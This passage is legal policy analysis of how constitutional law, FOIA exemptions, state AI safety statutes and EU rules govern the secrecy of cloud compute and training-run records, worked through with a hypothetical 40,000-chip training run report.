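Lu concludes that the amendment probably doesn't protect usage metrics but does protect encrypted content. Some of her premises are open to dispute. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption is like writing in a foreign language, which has never prevented the police from reading a letter they lawfully hold. Lu relies on later Supreme Court decisions that treat digital data as different in kind from physical objects.

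The more serious challenge is to Lu's comparison of usage logs with phone numbers. A minute of network records can reveal far more than a dialed number, such as how a developer splits its model across a thousand chips. Her article also predates *Chatrie v. United States*, the June 2026 decision in which the US Supreme Court narrowed the third-party doctrine. Police investigating a bank robbery had obtained location data from Google for phones near the bank. The government argued that the users had voluntarily shared this data, and that two hours of it was too little to count as a search.

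The Court disagreed, six to three. It held that location records reveal far more than bank slips or dialed numbers, and that people don't truly "share" them just by using their phones in ordinary ways. It also held that police conduct a search even when they take only a little data. A developer could make the same argument about telemetry, which is detailed, automatic, and unavoidable when training a large model in a rented data center.

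This argument is strong enough to show that "usage metrics" is too broad a category, but a court might well reject it. The Court was concerned with where people go, including visits to doctors and political meetings, and a chip's power draw doesn't reveal that. Since *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), companies have had weaker privacy claims than individuals when a regulator asks for their records. The majority also stressed that Google's users could view and edit their location history and so reasonably saw it as their own, whereas most cloud customers never see the operator's telemetry. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) notes that *Miller* and *Smith* are still good law, although they now cover less.

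Lu's conclusion therefore probably still holds for invoices and half-yearly totals, but it is less certain for network records, high-frequency chip measurements and job histories full of names.

Justice Gorsuch, who agreed only with the result, would have asked whether the data was the user's property. He pointed out that Google's terms called it "your" information and let users edit, export or delete it. AEI's *Judicial Conservatives Mostly AWOL in Chatrie* compares this to bailment, the legal term for leaving your property in someone else's care. Gorsuch is the only justice who takes this view for now, but if more did, a contract that made telemetry the customer's property could strengthen the customer's constitutional claim as well as its trade-secret claim.

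Even if opening a record counts as a search, the government can do it with a valid warrant, and sometimes with less. The operator also has rights. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to police on demand, because a hotel had no chance to take its objections to a neutral decision-maker before facing a penalty. A law that lets inspectors open an operator's raw records should give the operator that chance.

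If an operator's software flags a job as training and no employee checks it, an official who then opens the underlying data may learn more than the operator knew. Lu reports that two federal appeals courts have found that such follow-up went beyond the company's own search, while two others have allowed it. The cases involved abuse images, so they matter most if a regulator wants to see a customer's files. Having an employee review each flag would reduce the legal risk but expose the customer's data to one more person.

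The First Amendment limits what the government can make an operator say. The government can generally require a business to disclose uncontroversial facts if that isn't too burdensome. Lu thinks the date of a training run and the computing it used would qualify. An operator's opinion on whether a model could help criminals might not, and the cloud rule the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 came close to requiring such an opinion.

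Lu also argues that forcing an operator to write software that breaks its own encryption would be compelled speech, because courts have treated some code as expression. This is the weakest part of her case, since courts distinguish code that expresses ideas from code that only performs a function, and a decryption tool looks more like the latter. Lu replies that the large cloud companies' encryption is closely tied to their public promises about privacy. The question came up in 2016, when the FBI wanted Apple to help unlock an attacker's iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone another way and the courts never fully resolved the question.

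## How a freedom-of-information request for the records would be decided

A customer's contract with its operator does not bind a federal agency that receives the operator's records. Anyone, including a rival developer, can then request the records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) of 1966 without giving a reason. The agency can refuse only under one of nine exemptions.

Suppose Congress has passed a law that requires operators to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP to the Commerce Department and has no confidentiality clause. The operator of the hypothetical 40,000-chip run files a one-page report with its name, the number of chips, the total compute (1.2 × 10^26 FLOP), the dates (March 2 to May 30) and the names of the data sets the job read. In July, before the model's release, a journalist files a freedom-of-information request for the report.

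The department has 20 working days to answer, or 30 in unusual circumstances, though agencies often take much longer. If it refuses, the journalist can appeal within the department and then sue in federal court. The judge decides the matter from scratch, and the department has to prove that an exemption applies.

### Which records count as the agency's

FOIA covers only "agency records". Under *Department of Justice v. Tax Analysts* (1989), these are records that an agency has created or obtained and controls when the request arrives. The one-page report meets both conditions. The telemetry on the operator's disks doesn't, even if the law lets officials inspect it. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court held that the raw data from a federally funded diabetes study were not agency records, because the government had never used its right to obtain them.

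Since 2007, FOIA has covered records that a contractor keeps for an agency as part of managing the agency's records. If the Commerce Department hired a custodian to hold sealed copies of an operator's logs, a journalist could argue that FOIA covers those copies. The argument would be much weaker if the operator hired the custodian.

It also matters whether anyone at the agency has read the records. In *Judicial Watch v. Federal Housing Finance Agency* (2011), the agency had legal control of the mortgage company Fannie Mae's files, but the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that they were not agency records because nobody at the agency had read or relied on them. The status of telemetry kept at the operator's office is therefore more open to dispute if an inspector studies it there than if the inspector never opens it. Any copies or notes the inspector takes back to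 the department are almost certainly agency records. A hash that the operator has deposited is also an agency record, but the journalist would learn nothing from it.

### Exemption 4 and the meaning of "confidential"

Exemption 4 protects trade secrets, which courts define more narrowly under the exemption than in theft lawsuits. According to the Department of Justice's guide to the exemption, the D.C. Circuit requires a direct relationship between the secret and the process of making a product. Courts have accepted aircraft blueprints and drug formulas as trade secrets, but not a description of an airbag's features and performance. In August 2026 a court let the government withhold Tyson Foods' accounting method and production plan for beef with a climate-friendly label, partly as trade secrets, according to LAW.co's *Environmental Working Group v. Food Safety and Inspection Service* (2026).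 A developer's recipe for mixing its training data would probably qualify, but a chip count would not.

The exemption also protects confidential commercial or financial information that an agency obtains from a "person," which means anyone outside the federal government. The information can concern a third party, so an operator's report about its customer qualifies. Figures that officials calculate from companies' data, such as a total across four operators, usually qualify as well.

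It is less certain whether the government could withhold measurements that officials make themselves. In 1969 a court ordered the Veterans Administration to release its own tests of hearing aids, but in 2004 another court let the government withhold inspectors' observations of a company's raisins. Either ruling could apply to readings that an inspector takes by clamping a probe around a server's power cables.

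Courts have become stricter about what counts as commercial. In the leading case, the Bureau of Prisons withheld the names of companies that had supplied it with pentobarbital for executions, because the companies could lose business from the publicity. Judge Pillard (2023), writing for the D.C. Circuit, held that information must be commercial in itself, and that the commercial consequences of releasing it are not enough. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, took the same approach in *Center for Investigative Reporting v. United States Department of Labor*, where Judge Johnstone (2025) wrote the opinion ordering the release of federal contractors' reports on the makeup of their workforces. The American Society of Access Professionals' *FOIA Court Case Presentation Materials* (2026) summarizes it as a ruling that the reports are not commercial.

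For decades, though, most of the argument was about the word "confidential". In *National Parks & Conservation Association v. Morton* (1974), the D.C. Circuit held that information was confidential if its release would probably make it harder for the government to obtain such information in future, or would substantially harm the submitter's competitive position. In 1992 the same court limited this test to information that companies had to submit. Information they gave voluntarily was confidential if they didn't customarily publish it.

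The Supreme Court rejected the competitive-harm test in 2019. The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked how much each of about 321,000 stores took in food stamps every year. Witnesses at trial said competitors could use the figures to choose sites for new stores. The judge accepted that release could do some harm but not that the harm would be substantial, and ordered the figures released. The Supreme Court reversed, six to three. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), Justice Gorsuch reasoned that "confidential" meant "private" or "secret" when Congress passed FOIA, and that no dictionary of the time mentioned competitive harm.

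Under the new test, information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. The Court didn't decide whether the assurance is necessary, because the Department of Agriculture had promised the stores secrecy for decades.

Lower courts in Washington treat an assurance of confidentiality as relevant but not essential. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling in Food Marketing Institute* tells agencies that an assurance can be implied, for instance by a long history of protecting similar records. It also says that information loses its confidential character if the agency announced beforehand that it would publish the information. A new compute regulator has no history of protecting such records, so the wording of its reporting form would matter a lot. Courts have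 read a mere reference to FOIA on a loan application as a warning that the agency might release the information.

The department also needs evidence of how the owner treats the information, preferably in a sworn statement. The precautions that support a trade-secret claim are also relevant evidence here. In March 2026 a judge ruled on *The Washington Post*'s request for crash reports on cars with driver-assistance systems. FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026) reports that the judge looked at how each manufacturer treated its own data rather than at the industry as a whole. Tesla had submitted enough evidence to protect some of its data, but the government had to do more to justify withholding other manufacturers' data.

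### Foreseeable harm and separable parts

Under a second test that Congress added in 2016, an agency may withhold exempt information only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits release. The Supreme Court didn't consider this test in the food-stamp data case because the newspaper's request predated it. Courts have since disagreed about what counts as harm under Exemption 4.

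A federal judge in San Francisco held in 2019 that the protected interest is privacy itself. On that reading, any release of confidential information does harm, and the 2016 amendment adds no further requirement. A judge in Washington held the same year that the agency has to show something like genuine harm to the submitter's business. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, adopted the business-harm reading in *Seife v. FDA* (2022), a case about a drug company's clinical studies. Since 2019 the harm has not had to be substantial, but the agency must explain it in reasonable detail.

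Judges in Washington have mostly required a showing of business harm too, and they often ask whether disclosure would discourage companies from giving the government similar information. *JW v HHS* (2026), a recent ruling there, requires the agency to show both that the exemption applies and that disclosure would cause harm. The journalist can benefit from this because FOIA lets any requester sue in Washington.

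The department could meet the requirement by explaining how a rival would use the FLOP total to estimate the model's size and training data. Saying only that release "could cause competitive harm" probably wouldn't be enough.

The department must also release whatever it can reasonably separate from the exempt material. A judge has to rule on this even if the journalist never raises it. According to the Department of Justice's case summary *Rudometkin v. United States* (2025), the D.C. Circuit tied this duty to the harm requirement in June 2025. The government has to show that it couldn't separate and release more of the record without causing foreseeable harm. The department would therefore find it hard to defend blacking out a whole page because one line is sensitive.

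### Notice to the operator and a suit to block release

If the department thinks it may have to release the report, it must first notify the company that submitted it. A 1987 executive order requires agencies to give a company time to object and, if they overrule the objection, to explain why in writing. *FOIA Exemption 4 After Argus Leader And The FOIA Improvement Act* (Castellano, 2022) advises companies to consider the possibility of release whenever they submit confidential information.

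The operator is the submitter, but the customer has more to lose from disclosure. The operator may not care much whether the public learns the FLOP total, and may not know why the customer cares. Any contract clause on telling the customer about demands for its records should therefore also cover the submitter notice and let the customer supply its own evidence.

If the department decides to release the report anyway, the operator can sue to stop it, and the customer probably can too. Lawyers call this a reverse-FOIA suit. Such suits follow *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), in which Chrysler tried to stop a defense agency from releasing information about the carmaker's hiring of women and minorities. The Supreme Court held that FOIA's exemptions permit but don't require an agency to withhold records, so Chrysler needed some other law that prohibited release.

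It pointed to the Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. § 1905, which makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose business information when no law authorizes them to. An employee who does so loses the job and can go to prison for up to a year. The act covers much more than trade secrets, including a company's "operations" and "style of work". The Department of Justice's *FOIA Guide, 2004 Edition* (2004) explains that a company can't sue directly under the act. But it can sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging agency decisions, and argue that the release would violate the Trade Secrets Act.

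When the journalist sues, the department has to justify secrecy to a judge who owes its decision no deference. A customer that sues has to show that the department acted unlawfully, usually from the evidence already in the department's file, so the judge may not consider evidence the customer saved for court. The customer should also ask to join the journalist's suit, because the department might lose and decide not to appeal. The Department of Agriculture chose not to appeal when it lost the food-stamp case, which reached the Supreme Court only because a trade association appealed in its place.

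Before 2019 the D.C. Circuit held that the Trade Secrets Act covers at least everything in Exemption 4. If that is still true, the department can't choose to release exempt information unless another law authorizes it. The customer might also argue that the department doesn't have to show foreseeable harm, because the act prohibits release. The trial judge in *Seife* avoided this question by finding harm. The argument fits the words of the 2016 amendment, but it would give the amendment almost no effect in business cases, so courts have good reason to resist it.

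### When another exemption covers the whole report

The journalist's chances would be much worse if the operator had filed the same page under export-control law. Exemption 3 applies when another statute either leaves the agency no discretion to release a record or specifies what the agency may withhold. A statute passed since late 2009 must also cite the exemption by number. The Department of Justice's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2026) lists the Export Control Reform Act's secrecy provision, which covers license applications and required reports.

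Under Exemption 3, the department doesn't have to show foreseeable harm, and it may not have to release the separable parts of a record either. FOIA Advisor reports that in April 2026 a judge in Washington ruled for the Commerce Department against the law firm Husch Blackwell, which had requested the department's proposals to put foreign companies on an export blacklist. The judge repeated an earlier view that the duty to release separable parts doesn't apply to records under this exemption. The whole record, including the operator's name, could therefore stay secret unless the Secretary of Commerce made an exception in the national interest.

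The Defense Production Act of 1950, the basis for the AI reporting duties that President Trump revoked in 2025, offers less certain protection. One of its provisions bars the release of information from industry surveys if the company has asked for confidentiality, unless the President decides that secrecy would be contrary to national defense. This provision looks like an Exemption 3 statute, but it is not on the Justice Department's July 2026 list, which includes only provisions that a court has accepted. The act's only entry on that list covers reviews of foreign investment. A developer that relied on the industry survey provision might have to be the first to argue in court that it qualifies.

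The Trade Secrets Act doesn't fill this gap. Companies have argued that it counts as an Exemption 3 statute, but the Department of Justice has long disagreed, partly because a literal reading would exempt almost any business information the government holds from disclosure.

Even a statute on the list protects only the information its text describes. In the food-stamp dispute, the Department of Agriculture first relied on a law protecting information that stores submit when they apply to join the program. An appeals court held in 2014 that the law didn't cover the sales figures, because they came from payment processors. A compute operator that reports on its customers is in much the same position as the processors.

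Exemption 1 protects information that the government has properly classified for national defense or foreign policy. In the Husch Blackwell case, the exemption covered the blacklist proposals because they could reveal intelligence targets and enforcement priorities. An assessment of which foreign companies are renting chips through intermediaries might qualify. A routine report on an American developer's commercial training run probably wouldn't, and classifying the report would make it harder for the regulator's staff to use.

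Exemption 7 covers records compiled for law enforcement, including civil enforcement, but only if release would cause one of several listed harms. If the department were investigating the operator for falsifying its reports, it could withhold the page for as long as release might interfere with the case. It could also protect its methods, such as the rule for choosing which operators to inspect, if release would help someone evade the law. But it would have to identify the investigation or technique at risk. In March 2026 a judge rejected the tax agency's use of this exemption because the agency hadn't done so. Bank regulators have their own exemption, Exemption 8, but a compute regulator couldn't use it.

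### The report line by line

Without a confidentiality clause, whether the one-page report can be withheld depends on Exemption 4. Suppose the developer has not published any of these details, the operator has marked the page confidential, and the journalist sues in Washington. The likely results are below, along with those for a new request two years later. The journalist would need a new request because courts usually judge a refusal as of when the agency made it.

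| Line of the report | Request before the model's release | New request two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's name | Release | Release |
| 40,000 chips | Withhold | Probably release |
| 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | Withhold | Probably release |
| March 2 to May 30 | Withhold | Release |
| Data set names | Withhold, except those already public | Withhold those that still describe the current recipe |

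The operator's name is the easiest line to decide, because a large cloud company doesn't hide that it rents out chips. The operator could cite a 2021 ruling that protected the names of oil refineries that had applied for exemptions from a fuel rule, because applying was itself a business decision, but filing a compulsory report isn't such a decision. A better argument would be that the operator's name identifies the customer, for instance because only one of its customers could pay for 40,000 chips. The operator would have to prove this, as the D.C. Circuit rejected the government's similar claim about contract terms in the pentobarbital case for lack of evidence.

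The chip count describes how much computing a customer bought, and courts readily treat quantities as commercial. The journalist probably couldn't get the count released by arguing that anyone can estimate it from satellite images of the cooling equipment. In the crash-report case, the *Post* argued that Tesla drivers could already see their own cars' data on their phones, but the judge held that the compiled data could still be confidential. The journalist would have a stronger argument if the operator had publicized the 40,000 chips in a press release.

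The FLOP total is the hardest item to decide. The journalist could argue that it describes arithmetic, not trade, and exists only because a regulator wanted it. The department could answer that it is essentially the customer's purchase of chip-hours in another unit, and that rivals could use it to estimate the model's size. The department has the better argument. However, operators report only runs above 10^26 FLOP, so admitting that the report exists reveals that this run passed the threshold, and withholding the total hides only by how much.

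The dates lose most of their commercial value once the model is out, but the department can't consider them in isolation. Anyone who has the dates and assumes 40% utilization can calculate the FLOP total from the chip count, or the chip count (about 39,000) from the FLOP total. If the journalist asked again a month after the model's release, the department could safely release the dates only if it withheld both other figures. It would have to show the judge this arithmetic.

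The department would need to decide on each data set name separately. It would have to release any that already appear in the developer's EU summary of training data. It could probably withhold an in-house label such as "blend-12", which means little to anyone but rivals.

A folder named after a newspaper is a harder case. The developer should probably win if it can show that rivals don't know its sources and would copy them. It should lose if its only evidence of harm is the risk of a lawsuit, for much the same reason its trade-secret claim would be weak.

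These predictions depend on which court hears the case. Under the San Francisco judge's reading of the 2016 amendment, a chip count that the developer still kept private would remain exempt after two or even twenty years, because its release would itself count as the harm.

### The case for release

A journalist can't win simply by showing that the public needs the information. In *Seife*, a science writer wanted data behind a drug that the Food and Drug Administration had approved over its own reviewers' objections. The Second Circuit ruled for the government, noting that FOIA has no exception for releases that would serve public health. An argument based on the risks of advanced AI would presumably also fail under Exemption 4.

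It would help the journalist more to question who kept the information secret. The report came from the operator, but most of the secrets in it belong to the customer. The Farm Labor Organizing Committee (2026), a union seeking the names of tobacco buyers, argues in a pending case that the names are not confidential because the Labor Department got them from the growers. If the operator's contract did not protect usage data, the journalist could similarly argue that the operator was free to disclose the chip count. The journalist should also check whether the developer published the training compute of earlier models, because the decision depends on the developer's own practice.

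The journalist can also challenge the claim of harm. Operators have to file these reports, so releasing them wouldn't discourage filing, although it might make operators less candid. And if rivals have already estimated the FLOP total to within a factor of two, the department should have to explain what those rivals would gain from the exact figure.

Requesters may have the most success asking instead for the department's own conclusions about whether an operator complied, and its counts of reports received and inspections made. This information doesn't come from a company, so Exemption 4 generally doesn't apply to it. The department could still withhold internal advice under another exemption, but probably not the counts or a final decision. The public would also learn more about whether the law works from these records than from a chip count.

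These arguments reflect a broader complaint that business secrecy has expanded too far. *Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets* (Varadarajan, 2024) criticizes the *Argus Leader* decision for deferring too much to companies' habits of secrecy. Such cases have involved Boeing's submissions on the 737 Max after two crashes and injury figures from Amazon's warehouses. Justice Breyer, who partly dissented in the 2019 decision, feared that agencies would withhold information merely for convenience. Senators from both parties introduced a bill that year to restore the old competitive-harm test, but it failed. Varadarajan thinks courts can repair much of the damage by taking the word "commercial" seriously and requiring proof of harm.

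Gorsuch answers that Congress wanted a balance, and that companies cooperate more readily if they can trust the government with their information. This argument is persuasive for voluntary programs but weaker for compulsory reports, where the government already has the power to demand the information and the public has more reason to check how it uses that power.

For compute records, Varadarajan's criticism is strongest when a company wants to hide that it passed a legal threshold or that a regulator found its reports false. It is much weaker when the company wants to protect a data recipe or network settings, because disclosing those would help rivals far more than voters. The harm requirement, as courts in Washington and New York read it, separates these cases fairly well, but it protects the public only if someone requests the records and can afford to sue. Varadarajan therefore also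 wants agencies to publish more on their own initiative, but warns that their willingness to do so changes with each administration.

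## What a confidentiality clause in a compute law has to settle

The outcome of the journalist's request was hard to predict because the hypothetical law had no confidentiality clause, so a judge had to decide line by line what Exemption 4 covered. Congress could remove most of this uncertainty by adding a clause that satisfies Exemption 3, which would exempt the records from disclosure under FOIA. But a clause that only promised secrecy would leave many questions open, including which other officials may see the records, whether the regulator can use them in court, and when the secrecy ends.

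Legislators have already answered some of these questions for AI developers. California acted first with SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York followed with the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate). Governor Hochul signed the amended version in March 2026 (MLex, *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law*, 2026), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois added compulsory audits in SB 315, now the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly). All three states regulate developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In the EU, *Article 78* of the Artificial Intelligence Act imposes confidentiality on the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps apply the Act.

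| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, Article 78 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records kept from the public | Incident reports, assessments of risk from internal use, employees' reports | Incident reports, assessments of risk from internal use | As in California, plus unredacted audit reports and auditors' papers | Confidential information that authorities obtain while applying the Act |
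| Who may receive incident reports | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies | Other government bodies | As in California | Other EU authorities; foreign regulators under a confidentiality agreement |
| Trade secrets, before sharing | Officials must "strongly consider" the risk | Officials "may consider" the risk | Officials must "strongly consider" the risk | General duty of confidentiality |
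| Penalty for an official who leaks | None | None | None | Left to other laws |
| Whistleblowers | Developers' safety staff | No provision | Developers' safety staff | Exception for revealing wrongdoing |
| End of secrecy | No date | No date | No date | No date, but authorities must delete data they no longer need |

### Which records the clause covers

The state laws treat published documents and government filings differently. A developer that publishes a safety framework may redact what it must to protect its trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it has to describe what it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. Filings with the state are exempt from public-records requests. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, California's legislators amended the bill to move assessments of the risks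 of internal use from the published documents to the confidential filings.

Martinez (2025) notes that SB 53 allows redactions only in published documents. A developer that has signed a nondisclosure agreement with a supplier may therefore have to choose between breaking the agreement and filing an incomplete report. An operator that has promised to keep a customer's usage data secret would have the same problem, so a compute law should state that a required report doesn't breach any contract.

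None of the three state laws requires anyone to file chip counts, FLOP totals or telemetry, so they could protect an operator's records only in unusual cases. California and New York let members of the public report safety incidents, and an operator's own incident report might be exempt from public disclosure, although the Stored Communications Act usually stops a cloud company from volunteering a customer's records. The Illinois law could cover more, because auditors can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work. Those materials could include the operator's invoices to the developer, and any audit notes that reach the state are exempt.

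California and New York may eventually want usage records that their exemptions don't cover. California's Department of Technology must advise every year on whether to change the law's definitions, and must consider whether outsiders can verify which developers are covered. An operator's usage records would be an obvious way to verify that. New York's new AI office can add reporting requirements by rule. But each state's exemption covers only the kinds of report it lists, so a new report on computing would have to rely on the state's general protection for business secrets.

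Such lists are also easy to get wrong. New York exempts risk assessments filed under section 1421, although developers file them under section 1422. Illinois exempts employees' reports made under Section 30, but its whistleblower rules are in Section 20. Courts would probably read both provisions as the legislators intended, but a requester's lawyer could argue otherwise.

Article 78 avoids this problem because its coverage depends on how the authorities obtained the information. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their training compute and give that documentation to the Commission on request. Article 78 would protect the compute figure, and it would also protect a compute operator's invoice if the Commission obtained one. However, the Act does not require compute operators to report routinely to the Commission.

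### Who decides, and who else sees the records

Someone has to judge whether a trade-secret claim is true. Under SB 315, the auditor sees everything, but the developer can require the auditor to read the material on site and take no notes or copies. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general are entitled only to a redacted copy of the audit report, so they can't easily check whether the developer removed trade secrets or just embarrassing information. A compute regulator should receive the full report, with the operator and customer marking the lines they consider secret.

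The official who decides whether to disclose records also needs a test to apply. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a 2024 ruling by Germany's Federal Supreme Court on trade secrets in competition investigations. The court required disclosure to be suitable, necessary and appropriate, and weighed the needs of the investigation against the company's interest in confidentiality. A test like this lets the official consider the facts of each case, but a customer can't know in advance whether records of its workloads will be disclosed.

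Sharing a report with a federal agency can undo its protection, because a state's exemption doesn't bind the federal government. If California sent an incident report to the Commerce Department, a journalist could request it there under FOIA. In New York, reports stay exempt after the state's office passes them on, but only from requests made under New York law. The EU's rule for foreign regulators is better, because *Article 78* lets authorities share confidential information with them only under an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality.

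Confidentiality rules are harder to enforce against legislators because the Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in debate. A senator could read a customer's FLOP total aloud on the Senate floor without facing prosecution. But a committee that never sees the records can't tell whether the regulator is doing its job. The practical protection is to give committees summaries first and the underlying records only when they ask.

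The state laws don't address whether officials may use a report against the company that filed it, but legislators seem to have expected them to. Only the attorney general can sue for most violations, and Illinois sends incident reports directly to that office. This gives developers a reason to write as little as the law allows. By contrast, when a federal agency collects data for statistics under a pledge of confidentiality, federal law bars it from using the data against whoever supplied them. A compute law could offer the same assurance for data on national trends, but a threshold check would be pointless if the regulator couldn't act on the result.

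### Leaks, whistleblowers and expiry

The state laws set penalties for developers but none for a state employee who gives a developer's incident report to a rival. A large developer that fails to report an incident can owe $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois. The federal Trade Secrets Act applies mainly to federal employees, so it generally wouldn't cover the state employee either. By comparison, under the federal statistics law, someone who knowingly leaks confidential data can face five years in prison and a $250,000 fine.

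California and Illinois forbid developers to silence or punish employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents. This doesn't protect a data-center technician who notices that an operator halves its utilization figures, because the technician doesn't have that responsibility and usually doesn't work for a developer. California's legislators also removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections, and data centers depend heavily on contractors. New York dropped both whistleblower protections and outside audits from its final law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

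General employment law may protect the technician. A 2016 federal statute also gives anyone who reveals a secret in confidence to a government official, to report a suspected violation, immunity from trade-secret claims. But the operator might still fire the technician or sue for breach of contract.

None of the four texts specifies when secrecy ends. Article 78 requires authorities to delete data they no longer need, which protects the company but means the public never sees the data. A New York bill, which BillTrack50 (2025) lists as dead since June 2026, would have required companies to reapply periodically for exemptions from the state's public-records law. Periodic renewal would place the burden on the companies that benefit from secrecy, and many would probably let the protection lapse once a secret was no longer valuable enough to justify reapplying.

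### The EU's secrecy clause for data centers

The EU has a much stricter clause for data centers' environmental figures. A 2023 directive requires operators to report them, and a March 2024 regulation sets out the details. The rules cover every data center with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, or about 60 H100 servers. Operators report each site's energy and water use, waste heat and data traffic to a European database. The Commission sees all the figures, each member state sees those for its own territory, and the public sees only national and EU totals.

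Article 5(5) of the regulation also requires the Commission and member states to keep each site's figures confidential. It classifies the figures in advance as commercially sensitive under the EU's laws on access to documents and environmental information, so an official who receives a request has no decision to make about releasing them.

Schmidt and Joyner (2026) traced this wording to industry proposals in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, an investigation for the journalism group Investigate Europe. The Commission's December 2023 draft provided for publishing totals but didn't rule out requests for the rest of the data. Early in 2024 Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, proposed identical wording that ruled out such requests. The final regulation adopted it almost word for word. In early 2025 a senior Commission official reminded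 national authorities by email that they were "obliged" to keep the figures confidential.

In comments on the draft quoted in Landmark Chambers' *The EU Data Centre Regulation*, Microsoft argued that rivals could use a site's electricity and traffic figures to see where demand was growing and where to invest. It also feared attacks, since a site's total bandwidth indicates how much traffic would overwhelm it. It added that the figures might draw attention to discreet sites that handle government data.

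These arguments justify secrecy for some of the figures, but it is hard to see how attackers would use a site's yearly water consumption. The clause also relies only on commercial interests, as Landmark Chambers points out, not on the security exception in international law.

The Commission told Investigate Europe that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. An anonymous EU official added that the Commission had analyzed many comments and adopted a text reflecting them. In the Commission's favor, Landmark Chambers notes that it received more than a hundred submissions and rejected other suggestions from the same two lobbyists. According to people close to the matter, officials worry that operators would stop reporting if each site's figures became public. But even with secrecy, only 36% of eligible data centers, about 770, had reported by April 2026, and the Commission considered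 only 80% of the data reliable. Secrecy evidently hasn't led to good compliance, though publishing the figures might make it worse.

The main legal objection comes from the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on access to environmental information that binds the EU but not the United States. It allows governments to withhold commercial information, but they must interpret this exception narrowly and weigh the public interest. In C-266/09, a 2010 pesticide case, the EU's Court of Justice held that officials must do this weighing for each request. Legislators may set general criteria to guide them but can't replace the weighing with a blanket rule. The treaty's compliance committee later criticized Slovakia for declaring whole categories of information about nuclear plants confidential.

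Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause could break EU transparency rules. Jerzy Jendrośka, who spent 19 years on the committee, couldn't recall a comparable case in two decades. On this evidence, the clause looks hard to defend, at least if it allows no exceptions.

In May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission, calling the clause "unlawful" and asking it to delete what they called Microsoft's amendment (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026, *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*). The Commission was already revising the regulation and had signaled that it would keep the clause largely intact. Microsoft said it supported more transparency while protecting confidential business information.

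The revised rules, released on September 21, would give each data center a public sustainability label from 2027, subject to two months of scrutiny by Parliament and the Council (The Brussels Times, *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges*, 2026). Schmidt and Joyner had reported in April that the planned scores would cover only a few indicators and that most of what operators report would stay secret. On September 30, *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres’ energy and water use* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the newsroom Lighthouse Reports had filed a complaint under the Aarhus Convention.

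A site's yearly energy figure can reveal how much computing a customer used if the site has only one customer. A data center that ran nothing all year except the hypothetical 40,000-chip job, at 42 megawatts for 90 days, would report about 91 gigawatt-hours for its computing equipment. Dividing that by 1.05 kilowatts, each chip's share of a server's power, gives the 86.4 million chip-hours on the invoice. The same figure from a site with 300 customers would reveal almost nothing about any of them. If officials could consider each request separately, they could withhold the first figure and release the second.

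### What a broken promise of secrecy can cost

If the EU removes its clause, it will have to decide what happens to figures operators have already reported. In the United States, the government may have to pay compensation if it discloses records it promised to keep secret.

*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) concerned the safety data that pesticide makers give the Environmental Protection Agency to register their products. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million producing its data. It challenged rules that let the agency publish some of the data and use them to assess rivals' products. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes. Whether it had to pay Monsanto depended on what the law promised when the company submitted the data:

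- Before October 1972, the law promised nothing. Monsanto had no reasonable expectation of secrecy, so disclosing these data would not be a taking.
- From October 1972 through September 1978, the law promised secrecy for data that the company marked as trade secrets. Breaking that promise could be a taking.
- From October 1978, the law stated how the agency could use and disclose the data. A company that submitted data anyway had accepted those terms in exchange for the chance to sell its pesticide.

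The Court didn't block disclosure. It left Monsanto to claim compensation afterward.

If a compute law promised permanent secrecy in 2027 and Congress repealed the promise in 2031, customers could seek compensation for trade secrets in the reports from those four years. An old chip count would be worth little by then, but a data recipe still in use could be worth a great deal. Congress can avoid most of this risk by writing the permitted uses and an end date into the original law.

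A compute law can't avoid all of this risk, because the bargain in *Monsanto* depended on a government benefit, and developers don't need a license to train a model. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies report each brand's ingredients, which the state could then publish. The lead opinion didn't accept that permission to sell cigarettes was a benefit the state could trade for the secrets. The Supreme Court took a similar view of selling raisins in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). Announcing in advance that the government will publish current trade secrets may therefore not be enough. A law that keeps them confidential until they have lost most of their value is much safer.

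### xAI's challenge to compulsory publication

xAI has brought a takings claim against California's AB 2013, which requires developers of publicly available generative AI systems to publish a summary of their training data. It sued three days before the law took effect on January 1, 2026. According to Goodwin (2026), xAI's main argument is that the law takes xAI's trade secrets without compensation by forcing the company to publish them. xAI also argues that the law compels speech and is too vague.

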